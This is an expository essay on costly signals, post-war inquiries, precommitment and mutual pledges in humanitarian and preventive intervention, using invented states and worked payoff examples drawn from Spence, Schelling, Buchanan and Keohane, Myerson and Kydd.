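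A costly act may convey information when words do not. The standard model is in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973). Employers cannot tell workers who produce 2 from workers who produce 1, so they pay 2 to anyone with a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose that reaching level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Meeting the requirement raises anyone's pay by 1. If the required level is above 1, it costs the less productive workers more than they gain. If it is below 2, it is still worthwhile for the more productive ones. So with any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and employers can tell the two groups apart even though nobody in the example learns anything useful at school.

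Below 1, everyone would get the education, and above 2, nobody would. The signal separates the two groups only because it costs them different amounts. Signalling can also be wasteful. If half the workers belong to each group, employers pay everyone 1.5 without signalling. With signalling, the less productive get 1 and the more productive get 2 minus a cost of more than 0.5, so both groups are worse off.

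The expense of a war is, on its own, a poor signal that a government is sincere, though people sometimes argue otherwise. Suppose acting costs every claimant the same amount, c. Opportunists stay out if c is above 6, and sincere claimants stay out if c is above 8. A cost between 6 and 8 therefore separates them, but only because rescue is worth more than land in this example. If the land were worth 9, raising the cost would drive out the rescuers first. Handing the province to a neutral administration is a better signal because it takes away the land the opportunist wants.

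### A later inquiry with a penalty

Other states could create a good signal instead of relying on claimants to find one. Suppose every claimant must submit to an inquiry after the war. The inquiry finds against opportunists with probability 0.6 and, by mistake, against sincere claimants with probability 0.2. Anyone it finds against incurs a penalty F.

An opportunist now expects 6 − 0.6F from acting, which is negative when F exceeds 10. A sincere claimant expects 8 − 0.2F, which is negative when F exceeds 40. The penalty is the same for everyone, but an opportunist is three times as likely to incur it, so the expected penalty is higher for opportunists, as Spence's signaling model requires.

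| Penalty | Opportunist's expected gain | Sincere claimant's expected gain | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 8 − 1 = 7 | both |
| 20 | 6 − 12 = −6 | 8 − 4 = 4 | sincere claimants only |
| 50 | 6 − 30 = −24 | 8 − 10 = −2 | neither |

With a penalty below 10, every state still makes the claim, and the audience still believes a claimant is sincere with probability 0.4. The audience learns more once the inquiry reports, but by then the war is over and Bermark may have annexed the province. Of 100 claimants, the inquiry finds against 36 opportunists and 8 sincere states, so a state is sincere with probability 8/44, or about 0.18, if the inquiry finds against it and 32/56, or about 0.57, if the inquiry finds in its favor.

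With a penalty above 40, nobody intervenes, either on a pretext or to rescue people, so Arland's principle does not deter a government from carrying out a massacre.

When the penalty is between 10 and 40, only sincere claimants act, so the audience can believe them. Sincere claimants lose less when the penalty is near the bottom of that range. Their expected loss is 2.2 at a penalty of 11 and 7.8 at a penalty of 39, which is nearly everything the rescue was worth to them. But nobody knows exactly what the province is worth to Bermark, so it would be sensible to set the penalty somewhat above the minimum. A penalty of 20 deters any opportunist whose prize is below 12.

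A penalty in this range deters opportunists, so every state the inquiry punishes is a sincere one that it has misjudged. Other governments can work this out, so they will be tempted to waive the penalty, and if opportunists expect that, it will no longer deter them. The penalty is credible only if governments are willing to punish a state they think is probably innocent, or if they have given up the power to pardon it.

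The range of separating penalties can also disappear. A type that values acting at V and faces an adverse finding with probability q is deterred when the penalty F exceeds V/q, so a separating penalty exists only if V/q is lower for the opportunist. Other things equal, the range disappears if the opportunist's prize rises from 6 to 24, or if the inquiry catches only 15 percent of opportunists instead of 60. Smaller changes in both also eliminate it, since a prize of 12 and a detection rate of 30 percent give the same V/q of 40.

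If the prize rises further, the penalty does harm. With a prize of 30, opportunists stay out only when F exceeds 50. A penalty of 45 would then deter the rescuers but not the opportunists, and the audience should conclude that anyone who appeals to principle is an opportunist.

Conversely, a poor inquiry can look better than it is. An inquiry that decided by coin toss would find against each type half the time, but a penalty between 12 and 16 would still separate the types, again only because rescue is worth 8 and land 6. If both were worth the same, a penalty could separate the types only if the inquiry was more likely to find against opportunists than against sincere claimants.

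### Why the inquiry has to test facts

So far every sincere claimant has been right about the facts. Now suppose that Bermark's ministers sincerely believe Corvian rule over the province is a grave wrong, regardless of what the police have done.

If the inquiry tests only sincerity, it finds against these believers with probability 0.2, the same as for genuine rescuers. If the war is also worth 8 to both groups, any penalty that deters the believers deters the rescuers too. Suppose 15 of the 40 sincere claimants are such believers. A penalty of 20 deters the 60 opportunists, but more than a third of the remaining wars are ones that Arland never meant to permit.

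An inquiry into facts can do better if everyone knows beforehand which facts count. It might test whether government forces had killed more than a stated number of civilians in the preceding months, and whether the intervening army left by a stated date. Bermark's ministers can estimate the number of deaths as accurately as anyone else. If they know that the inquiry will find against them with probability 0.6, a penalty above 8/0.6, or about 13.3, deters them. A penalty between 13.3 and 40 then deters both opportunists and believers while still letting rescuers act.

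Asking "Was there a grave wrong?" would not work, because the believers are confident of the answer. The penalty also doesn't deter ministers who trust a false report that hundreds have died, because they will think their chance of losing is 0.2 when it is really 0.6. They will invade and quite possibly incur the penalty. Punishing them afterwards doesn't prevent this war, though it may make the next government check its intelligence more carefully.

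An intervener that lies about its motive can also pass a test of facts if the facts it cites are true. Weden, which ended a genocide to get cheap oil, would pass, and Arland might not mind. Arland would mind more about a conqueror with some accurate complaints, such as Hitler when he invoked self-determination for Czechoslovakia's large German minority. So the inquiry has to examine both the conditions the intervener found and what it did afterwards.

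### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for preventive war

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed an institution much like this inquiry. They thought preventive war could sometimes be justified, but only within a system that held governments to account before and after the war.

A state that wanted to start such a war would first enter into a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would put its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body judge the war later. That body would go into the country, compare what it found with what the state had said, and judge whether the state had used proportionate force. If the verdict went against the state, it would face sanctions and, if it was occupying the country, have much less say in running it. An opportunist would therefore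 have less to gain from the war.

The scheme also covers states that oppose the war. If the inquiry found that the threat had been real, the states that blocked action would face sanctions. According to Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, they might have to help pay for reconstruction or supply peacekeeping troops. A government that vetoes a justified war to protect a client is also exploiting the rules, and it faces very few consequences under the present Charter. But governments with honest doubts might vote for war to avoid the risk of sanctions.

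If the Council still refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. Under the current Charter, a state that fights in self-defence reports on its own actions and faces no consequences if the report is poor.

In one of their notes, they write that members of the World Trade Organization hesitate to defend their own trade practices with legal arguments that other states could later use to justify protectionism. This is a small piece of evidence that, at least in trade disputes, governments think a precedent has consequences, whereas Luban doubted that states act on doctrines because somebody has endorsed them.

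### Objections to the scheme

The model assumes that the inquiry reaches the right answer more often than not. Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, doubts that this holds for preventive war. A government that wants to fight has a strong incentive to overstate the threat and will probably not share all of its intelligence. Including more governments in the discussion would not necessarily improve the answer. In a related essay, Buchanan suggested excluding states with recent records of serious human rights violations, but Lister replies that this would exclude nearly every state likely to use the procedure, including the United States.

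After a war, an inquiry can find out some of what it needs to know. Inspectors established that Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons that the Bush administration had described, but they could not have established whether Saddam Hussein would have attacked anyone ten years later. An inquiry into weapons might have error rates like those in the example, while an inquiry into a rival's future intentions might be closer to the coin toss. Because a massacre leaves bodies and witnesses, this kind of institution also suits rescue better than prevention.

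In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee argues that anyone who defends a preventive attack must show how its target can be morally liable to attack for an aggression that is only expected, and that Buchanan and Keohane have not shown this. Better inquiries would not remove this objection. In the example, a penalty of 20 might ensure that every claimant is honest and well informed, but an attack could still wrong the people it kills, who have not yet done anything. Lee treats humanitarian intervention differently because the wrong is usually already happening, so his objection leaves open whether a similar inquiry would be acceptable for Arland's original principle.

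Banta's own objection concerns the occupation that follows an invasion. He thinks the occupation of Iraq would have gone no better under the scheme, even with strong evidence of weapons in 2003 and an American promise to accept the verdict. Iraq needed about 500,000 troops by one common planning figure, 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, and the United States never had even 200,000 there. Yet announcing a force of 500,000 before the war would have looked like a plan for conquest.

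That last point is a problem for signalling generally, because a government that prepares properly for the aftermath of a war may look like one that means to stay. A rescuer may therefore have to choose between appearing sincere and being competent. Banta's wider conclusion is less secure because it rests on one imagined history of an unusually divided country. The scheme would also judge proportionality, so leaders who expected to be held responsible for a botched occupation might have planned it differently. Banta argues that the mistakes came from incentives and illusions that the inquiry would not have affected.

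### Who makes a strong state pay

Banta also reports an objection by the theorists Richard Tuck and Nicholas Rengger that a system able to bind the most powerful states would have to be close to a world sovereign, and there isn't one. Even governments that could impose a penalty may not want to. Bagnoli (2024) discusses the "sanctioner's dilemma", which arises when punishing a strategically important state would damage cooperation that everyone else needs.

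Selective enforcement undermines the penalty in this example. Suppose that weak states always pay when they lose, but strong states pay only a fifth of the time. A strong opportunist's chance of paying falls from 0.6 to 0.12, so the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. But a penalty above 40 already deters sincere weak rescuers. No single penalty can deter strong opportunists without also deterring these rescuers unless strong states pay more than a quarter of the time. The alternative is to set a higher penalty for strong states, which they would have to agree to.

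Buchanan and Keohane foresaw that strong states might promise to pay and then refuse. They answer in a note that a state could place assets in escrow before the war. They cite the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran, which used escrow. They also suggest that the Council could decide beforehand to treat votes on the inquiry and its penalties as procedural, so that a permanent member could not veto its own punishment.

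A deposit of 20 would work as a signal even if it were voluntary. A sincere claimant expects to lose 4, which it can afford, while an opportunist expects to lose 12. The audience could then assume that any state that refused to pay was an opportunist.

However, the state must also be worse off if it refuses the deposit and invades anyway. Let D be what it then loses in allies, bases and money. If D is 7, the opportunist would get −1 from invading without a deposit, so it stays at home, while the sincere claimant pays the deposit because it would rather lose 4 than 7. If D is only 1, as it might be for a superpower, both types invade without paying the deposit, the sincere one because it would rather lose 1 than 4. Observers then can't infer a superpower's motives from its refusal to pay.

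So the dispute over enforcement is partly about the size of D. According to Banta, Buchanan thinks it is considerable, because states that want to use preventive force need credibility and allies, and weaker states would join to restrain the strong. A note in *The Preventive Use of Force* gives a rough idea of the money involved. Other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved. When the article appeared, the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the 2003 war, which the Council had not approved. The wars also differed in other ways, since the first reversed an actual invasion and wealthy neighbours felt threatened. And the lack of approval did not stop the United States from fighting the second.

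### Authorising intervention in advance

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane suggested letting the country that might need help make the decision in advance. An elected government could sign a contract authorising a chosen group of democratic states to intervene on its territory if violence overwhelmed it, or possibly if there were a military coup. These guarantors could act if the Security Council failed to. Buchanan and Keohane had by then become sceptical of the democratic coalition in their earlier scheme, because Russia and China would see it as a hostile alliance. Chinese participants had reacted fiercely to a similar American plan at meetings in Shanghai and Beijing.

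The contract's conditions seem designed to leave little room for interpretation. Only violence or the threat of it would trigger the contract, so a guarantor could not invade over what it called "creeping authoritarianism". A legitimate government could cancel at any time, but coup leaders could not. Nine of the Council's fifteen members could annul a contract, with no veto, if the protected government became repressive or threatened its neighbours. Guarantors would also have to accept scrutiny before and after any intervention.

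One reason they give for signing concerns borrowed justification. A state that feared a neighbour might invade on a humanitarian pretext, to take resources or territory, could at least choose its rescuers in advance. If Corvia had named Arland and two distant democracies, Bermark's foreign minister could still read out the declaration, but every listener would know that Corvia had chosen somebody else. Other governments could check the list of signatories instead of judging whether he was sincere, which is much harder.

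The contract is a commitment device for the state that signs it, and perhaps a weaker one for the guarantors. Buchanan and Keohane admit that guarantors might back out because of changed alliances or public opinion at home. They hope that concern for its reputation would give a guarantor another reason to act, and they want the triggers to be very clear so that backing out would be embarrassing. The political damage from abandoning a public commitment is called an *audience cost*. Vulnerable governments might also be reluctant to sign, for fear of looking weak.

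The proposal also leaves a large gap because it covers only violence that an elected government has lost the power to stop, and governments themselves often commit the worst massacres. A dictator would not be eligible, and an elected government planning to attack a minority could cancel the contract first, unless others decided that it was no longer legitimate. In Arland's original case, the Corvian police were doing the shooting. The contract would help expose Bermark's claim, but it would not give Arland any right to step in.

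### Approval by a body that is hard to persuade

States can already submit their claims to others by asking the Security Council for approval. Political scientists including Alexander Thompson and Terrence Chapman have argued that the Council's approval is informative because it is hard to get. Its members have conflicting interests, and some are suspicious of any use of force by the state that is asking. If they approve anyway, other governments and their publics can infer that the state's aims are probably limited.

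The argument follows from the same arithmetic as the inquiry. Suppose the Council approves half of all sincere claims and a tenth of opportunist ones. Out of 100 claimants, 40 of them sincere, it approves 20 who are sincere and 6 who are not, so its approval raises the audience's belief that a claimant is sincere from 0.4 to about 0.77. If a close ally of the claimant instead approves 98 percent of sincere claims and 80 percent of opportunist ones, the ally's approval raises that belief only to about 0.45.

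Refusals work the other way round, so a government loses much more credibility when its friends reject its justification than when its critics do. When the Council refuses, belief falls only from 0.4 to 0.27, because the Council also turns down half of the honest claims. When the ally refuses, belief falls to about 0.06.

These numbers hold only if members vote on the merits. If the claimant can buy votes with aid or trade deals, opportunists will win approval more often, and approval will be weaker evidence of sincerity. A permanent member may also veto a sincere claim for reasons unrelated to the massacre. Erik Voeten explains differently why approval matters. In his account, the Council is mainly a place where governments agree on limits to the use of power. An approved war is reassuring because it stays within what the major states will tolerate, even if they have learned nothing about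 the claimant's motives.

On either account, the members judge a proposed war partly by how it affects them. They would probably refuse a war that threatened their own security or trade, which is useful to know for a government that mainly fears for its own security or trade. Corvia has no seat on the Council, and if the members did not much care who governed the border province, they might approve Bermark's invasion in exchange for something else.

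## Models of unconditional restraint, conditional restraint and shared pledges

Arland can limit what its own government will be free to do, though it cannot control how the Security Council votes or what Bermark's ministers say. It could renounce force altogether, promise to refrain from force for as long as others do, or join other governments in a pledge. Whether any of these helps depends largely on why the other side might attack.

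### Why giving up an option can help

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) illustrates the idea with the sale of a house. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay only $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all. His claim has become true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. The seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

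The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the person who holds it a small sum to cancel it, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the bet will pay nothing. A commitment works best when nobody has both the power and a motive to release the person who made it.

Schelling lists several other devices. A negotiator can send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, or one with interests of its own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. Diplomats can stir up public opinion at home until any concession would look like appeasement. A union that bargains with many employers can point out that conceding to one would weaken its position with the others. Two people who each promise the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does the same can pay in small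 instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment.

He also thought commitments were more convincing when they rested on a principle. A union can hardly stake its reputation on a wage of $2.0714, but it can stake it on a cost-of-living rule that gives that figure, and backing down would then put the rule itself at risk. This gives governments a reason to announce principles even though opponents can misuse them. But an opponent can weaken such a commitment by disputing what the principle requires, because people who disagree about that can't tell whether the government has kept it. Bermark's foreign minister does this to Arland by reading out the declaration. If Arland's voters half believe that their principle permits the invasion, accepting the invasion no longer looks like breaking a promise.

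Being unable to do something can also protect people from pressure. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, so threatening them is pointless. Unconditional restraint could likewise protect Arland from manufactured conditions. If its constitution forbade sending troops abroad, Corvian rebels could not hope to draw those troops in by provoking a massacre.

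Restraint is a promise, and a promise can be hard to make binding even when both sides want it to be binding. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would release his prisoner if the prisoner could bind himself not to inform the police. The prisoner might do so by confessing to a crime of his own, so that each could expose the other.

### Fearful and greedy adversaries

Suppose that Arland and Bermark now face each other directly, and each must decide whether to attack or hold back. Bermark may be fearful or greedy, with these invented payoffs:

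| | Fearful Bermark gets | Greedy Bermark gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Only Bermark attacks | 3 | 6 |
| Both attack | 2 | 2 |
| Only Arland attacks | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability, as Bermark sees it, that Arland will attack. A fearful Bermark expects a payoff of 4(1 − p) from holding back and 3(1 − p) + 2p from attacking, so it holds back when p is below one third. A greedy Bermark also expects 4(1 − p) from holding back, but expects 6(1 − p) + 2p from attacking. Attacking is always better by 2, so it attacks whatever it believes about Arland.

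A credible pledge of restraint brings p close to zero. The fearful Bermark then holds back, but the greedy one attacks a country it knows will not attack, and gets 6 instead of the 2 it would get if both attacked.

Luban borrowed from Schelling the image of two men who may each shoot in self-defence. It describes the case where both sides act from fear, which political scientists call the security dilemma when it arises between states. Jervis observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the lack of an international sovereign makes cooperation hard even for states that are satisfied with what they have.

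In Schelling's version, peace is worth 1 to each side and a war that both start is worth 0. An attacker who achieves surprise gains h, and the victim loses h. Each side should hold back if the chance of the other attacking is below 1 − h. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives a similar game with payoffs of 50, 40, 20 and 0, where the threshold is one third, as it is here.

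In Schelling's model, both sides held back if the basic risk of a mistaken or irrational attack was below a certain threshold, and both attacked for certain if it was above it. Fear did not build up gradually as each side worried about the other's worries. If the threshold is between 30 and 40 percent, a pledge that lowers Bermark's estimate from 40 percent to 30 percent could therefore prevent a war, while one that lowers it from 90 percent to 40 percent would change nothing.

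Arland does not know whether Bermark is fearful or greedy. Suppose Arland has the fearful type's payoffs, and that without a pledge both sides would attack, giving Arland a payoff of 2. With an unconditional pledge, Arland gets 4 if Bermark is fearful and 0 if it is greedy, so the pledge is worth making if Bermark is more likely to be fearful than greedy. If an unanswered attack would end Arland's independence, the payoff of 0 might instead be −6, and Arland would have to be at least 80 percent sure that Bermark was fearful.

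Arland can improve these odds by defending itself. Schelling shows in a footnote that the greedy case can turn into the fearful one if surprise attacks often fail. Suppose that Arland's defences stop three surprise attacks out of four, and that a failed attack leaves Bermark with the same payoff of 2 as a war both sides started. Attacking alone is then worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 to the greedy Bermark, the same as to the fearful one, so a pledge not to attack works on both. A country may even gain by weakening its own ability to surprise others, or by paying for a rival's alarm system. Schelling compares this with two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

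What Arland renounces therefore matters a lot. If it gives up attacking but keeps strong defences, it can reassure a fearful neighbour without tempting a greedy one. If it gives up defence as well, the greedy one can still get 6. In practice, many weapons can be used for both attack and defence, so a neighbour may not be able to tell what Arland has given up.

### Why a threat also needs a promise of restraint

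Arland could also make its restraint conditional and penalize Bermark if it attacks. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, points out that a large and likely penalty is not enough, because a threat deters in proportion to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one.

Suppose Arland holds back at first but may later impose sanctions that cost Bermark 5. If it imposes them with probability 0.8 after an attack and 0.1 otherwise, the greedy Bermark expects 6 − 4 = 2 from attacking and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 from holding back, so it holds back. Now suppose Arland is so suspicious that it would impose sanctions with probability 0.5 even if Bermark had not attacked. Holding back is then worth only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so Bermark attacks, even though the probability of sanctions after an attack is still 0.8.

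With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 5, the probability of punishment after an attack must exceed the probability of punishment after good behaviour by more than 0.4. A country that punished every attack but also punished 70 percent of the neighbours who behaved well would not deter this Bermark, because the difference is only 0.3. Punishing half of all attacks and nobody else would deter it, because the difference is 0.5.

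Myerson thinks weak states mostly have to convince others of their resolve, because others doubt they will dare to fight. A very strong state can fight at less risk to itself, so others doubt it will stop once they have given way. He therefore thinks the strongest states most need a reputation for restraint and gain most from being seen to obey international law on the use of force. Myerson had already argued in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence* (2007) that international limits on a great power's use of force can increase its influence.

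This argument is theoretical, and Myerson's own rule suggests a reply. If a strong state can impose a penalty of 20, a difference of just over 0.1 between the probabilities is enough, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.65 would deter the greedy Bermark. But Bermark would expect −9 even from behaving well, which would give it good reason to look for allies or weapons that could reduce the penalty.

In his Jerusalem speech *The Power of Restraint in Strategies of Conflict and Peace*, Myerson (2008) warned that a country has to show restraint by setting limits on its actions that its adversaries can check, rather than by proclaiming high moral values. His example is Gandhi, who demonstrated against unjust laws but took care to show that he would obey the government in other matters. Myerson also thinks voters often reward leaders for resolve and take their own country's restraint for granted, which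 makes restraint harder to promise.

Restraint sometimes works without any threat. If Bermark attacks only to punish Arland for something it did and to discourage it from doing so again, a credible promise by Arland to stop removes Bermark's reason for attacking.

A greedy Bermark will still wonder whether Arland would impose the sanctions once the attack was over. In his 2009 article, Myerson shows how a promise and a threat can both be credible when two players meet twice. In the first round, each gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a player who exploits a friendly partner gets 50. In the second, each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a player who exploits a friendly partner gets 40. If both expect friendship in the second round only after friendship in the first, a player who exploits the other in the first round gains 20 but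 loses 30 in the second. Carrying out the threat is in each player's interest, because a player who expects aggression does best to be aggressive too.

But punishment also lowers the punisher's payoff from 50 to 20. Both players would therefore have reason to renegotiate and start again, and a greedy player that foresaw this would attack in the first round. Arland is less likely to forgive if other possible challengers are watching, since its reputation with them is also at stake.

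### How exactly to word the conditions

Schelling wanted threats to leave as little room for judgment as possible. Once a threat has failed, neither side wants it carried out, so both will look for a loophole. He recommended tying the threat to visible acts even if that made it somewhat arbitrary, for example by penalising people for carrying weapons instead of for using them.

Myerson warned in 2018 that exactly worded conditions invite evasion. If a country states its terms too starkly, others may find some unforeseen way to meet them that harms it just as much. He would rather state general principles and let sympathetic observers interpret them. The best judges are neutral countries that will criticise a wrongful response but are not hostile enough to condemn a rightful one. (His 2009 article was closer to Schelling's view. There he wrote that vague terms would tempt a country to deny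 its obligations.)

Suppose Arland announces that it will impose sanctions on Corvia if the police kill more than 1,000 civilians. Corvia's government could stop at 900, or leave the killing to a militia. Rebels would also know how many deaths they had to provoke to bring on sanctions. If Arland instead promises to respond to "a grave wrong", it can excuse itself from acting whenever acting is inconvenient, and another state, Bermark, can quote the phrase to defend an invasion.

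General wording therefore makes evasion harder but borrowing easier. Myerson's neutral judges could reduce the borrowing, but only if other governments accept their rulings, and Bermark would rather judge for itself. Schelling and Myerson agree that a graded response helps. If sanctions grow with the number of deaths, no one has reason to keep deaths just below a particular number or to provoke enough of them to reach it, and Arland can show early, at little cost, that it means what it says.

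### Restraint as a costly signal

Arland might find out which Bermark it faces by taking a limited risk. The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed a theory of this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), and discussed the steps Mikhail Gorbachev took to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states are.

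*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives payoffs for the model. A benign state, like the fearful Bermark, gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a partner that cooperates. A hostile state, like the greedy Bermark, gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Both types get −1 if they cooperate and their partner does not, and 0 if neither cooperates. The two states play twice, and the stakes in the first round can be smaller or larger than those in the second.

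Suppose that each state gives the other a one-third chance of being benign, and takes cooperation in the first round as proof of it. Each type then expects the following total from the two rounds:

| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Benign: cooperate / defect at first | Hostile: cooperate / defect at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
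| 3 | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 |

In the middle row, a benign state that cooperates at first expects to break even in that round, with a one-third chance of gaining 2 and a two-thirds chance of losing 1. It expects 0.67 from the second round, because by then it knows whether its partner is benign. If it defects at first, it expects 0.33 and then nothing, because nobody will trust it. A hostile state can take 0.67 at once by exploiting a benign partner. It could also cooperate first and exploit the partner later, but would lose 0.33 on average while it waited.

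When the first-round stakes are only 0.4, hostile states also cooperate so that they can exploit their partners in the second round, when more is at stake. Cooperation is then no longer evidence that a state is benign. At stakes of 3, even benign states will not risk cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation separates the two types if the first-round stakes are between two thirds and two times those of the second round. For instance, Arland might withdraw from a district that it could survive losing but that a greedy Bermark would want to seize at once.

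*Offensive realists*, who think states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that a suitable middle range often exists. Kydd replied, in a later book that Yoder and Haynes quote, that benign states can always find one, however little they trust each other. This is true in the model, because only a hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating. But the range becomes very narrow. If each side gives the other a one-in-ten chance of being benign, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. At one in a hundred, it must be worth between 2.00 and 2.04 percent. No government can measure stakes that precisely, and both governments would have to measure them alike. (In a laboratory test with 321 subjects, the signal worked in the expected direction, but players cooperated less than the model predicts.)

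### Pledges that bind only once enough others join

Some promises leave a party worse off if it makes them alone but better off if everyone makes them. Suppose ten governments are each considering renouncing preventive war. Each renunciation lowers that government's own payoff by 3 and raises every other government's payoff by 1. A government that renounces it alone loses 3, but if all ten do, each gains 9 − 3 = 6.

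A *threshold pledge* removes the risk of going first because it binds nobody until a stated number of governments have signed. If the threshold is six, the sixth to sign brings the pledge into force and gains 5 − 3 = 2. A seventh government already gets 6 from the members' restraint and would fall to 3 by joining. So membership stops at six, and each government may delay signing in the hope of being one of the four outside.

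If the pledge takes effect only once all ten governments have signed, nobody can lose by signing, because each signature either has no effect or binds the other nine as well. But a single government that prefers the old rules can block the pledge. Similarly, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not.

The members could instead restrain themselves only towards one another. An outsider would then not benefit from their restraint, and the seventh government would gain 3 by joining. This arrangement works better for a promise not to attack than for a promise to give up a doctrine, because if members still claim the doctrine against outsiders, anyone can keep quoting it.

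### One mutual pledge, step by step

Two pledges can also refer directly to each other. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the study of such commitments to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's.

Conditional commitments are easy to get wrong. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Promises to copy each other are also unreliable. If Arland and Bermark each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both hold back or both attack. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment depend on what the other side has committed to, rather than on what it does.

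One example is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. The same arrangement would work for Arland and Bermark even if both were greedy, provided each could hand its decision to a commander of a known type and could not take it back.

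If Arland has appointed a flexible commander, Bermark's best choice is to appoint one too. Both commanders then hold back, and Bermark gets 4. If Bermark appoints a tough commander, both commanders attack and it gets 2. If it appoints nobody and attacks, Arland's commander attacks as well, and Bermark again gets 2. If it appoints nobody and holds back, Bermark gets 0, because Arland's commander cannot tell what a country without a commander will do and attacks anyway.

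A flexible commander is also safe for Bermark if Arland doesn't appoint one. If Arland has a tough commander, or has no commander and attacks, Bermark's flexible commander attacks too and gets 2, the most Bermark can get in either case. If Arland has no commander and holds back, Bermark's flexible commander attacks and gets 6. So no other choice ever gets Bermark more than appointing a flexible commander, and the same is true for Arland. Neither has to trust the other's motives or punish anyone afterwards, because Bermark can no longer get 6 if Arland has a flexible commander.

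The pledge protects only those who have made it, so a flexible commander would attack a country that has simply renounced force. To prevent this, the members would have to write an exception for unarmed neighbours and find a way to verify who was unarmed.

Moshe Tennenholtz had proposed a similar idea in 2004, using computer programs instead of lawyers. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes his solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the greedy payoffs, two players who submit this program earn 4 each, and if one switches to any other program, that player gets at most 2. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither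 player can gain by switching to another program.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes these early versions as brittle because they depend on an exact match. Even a stray comma could lead them to defect. Later programs search instead for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and defect if they find none. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved that two such programs cooperate with each other if they may search through long enough proofs, even though this seems circular, since each would first have to prove that the other cooperates.

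Duclaux and colleagues note that a constitution or a company's bylaws can serve the same purpose as a program if the other side can see how they work. In their experiments, players could sustain more cooperation when they could see more of each other's programs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch and colleagues argue that players who understand each other well enough to reach an ordinary equilibrium could often use that understanding to reveal commitments instead. This seems more plausible for two old trading partners than for Arland and Bermark, who cannot observe each other's cabinets.

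Conditional commitments can also support unfair arrangements. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with suitable devices, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure for itself. With the greedy payoffs, each can secure 2 by attacking. One such outcome is peace, which gives each 4. In another, Bermark always holds back while Arland attacks 40 percent of the time, which gives Arland 4.8 and Bermark 2.4. Bermark might accept this because the alternative is a war worth 2. The same devices could let two countries disarm each other or let one extort from the other, and the theorem does not determine which will happen.

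Such commitments also don't force anyone to reveal a hidden motive. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private types, but only for outcomes in which no type gains by posing as another. If an opportunist would gain by signing as a sincere rescuer, the pledge has to be designed differently.

### Observers, outsiders and rivals

Others must be able to see whether a government is keeping its pledge. Schelling remarks that someone who buys votes in a secret election may have to make payment depend on the candidate winning, because he cannot see how anyone voted. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both. Arland would likewise have to pledge visible acts, such as leaving by a stated date or admitting inspectors.

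A pledge also does not bind governments that have not joined. If twenty governments renounce force against everyone, a greedy outsider can get a payoff of 6 by attacking any of them it can surprise. If they renounce it only among themselves, a fearful outsider may see a hostile alliance and think them more likely to attack. The members could offer outsiders the same protection in return for the same restraint, though a greedy outsider would accept only if it expected the members to resist an attack.

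When the first binding offer wins, rivals may also commit themselves too fast. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, and a buyer and seller who bargain by letter. The buyer signs a promise to pay no more than $16,000, and before it arrives the seller signs one to accept no less than $19,000. They can no longer make a sale that both would have preferred to no sale.

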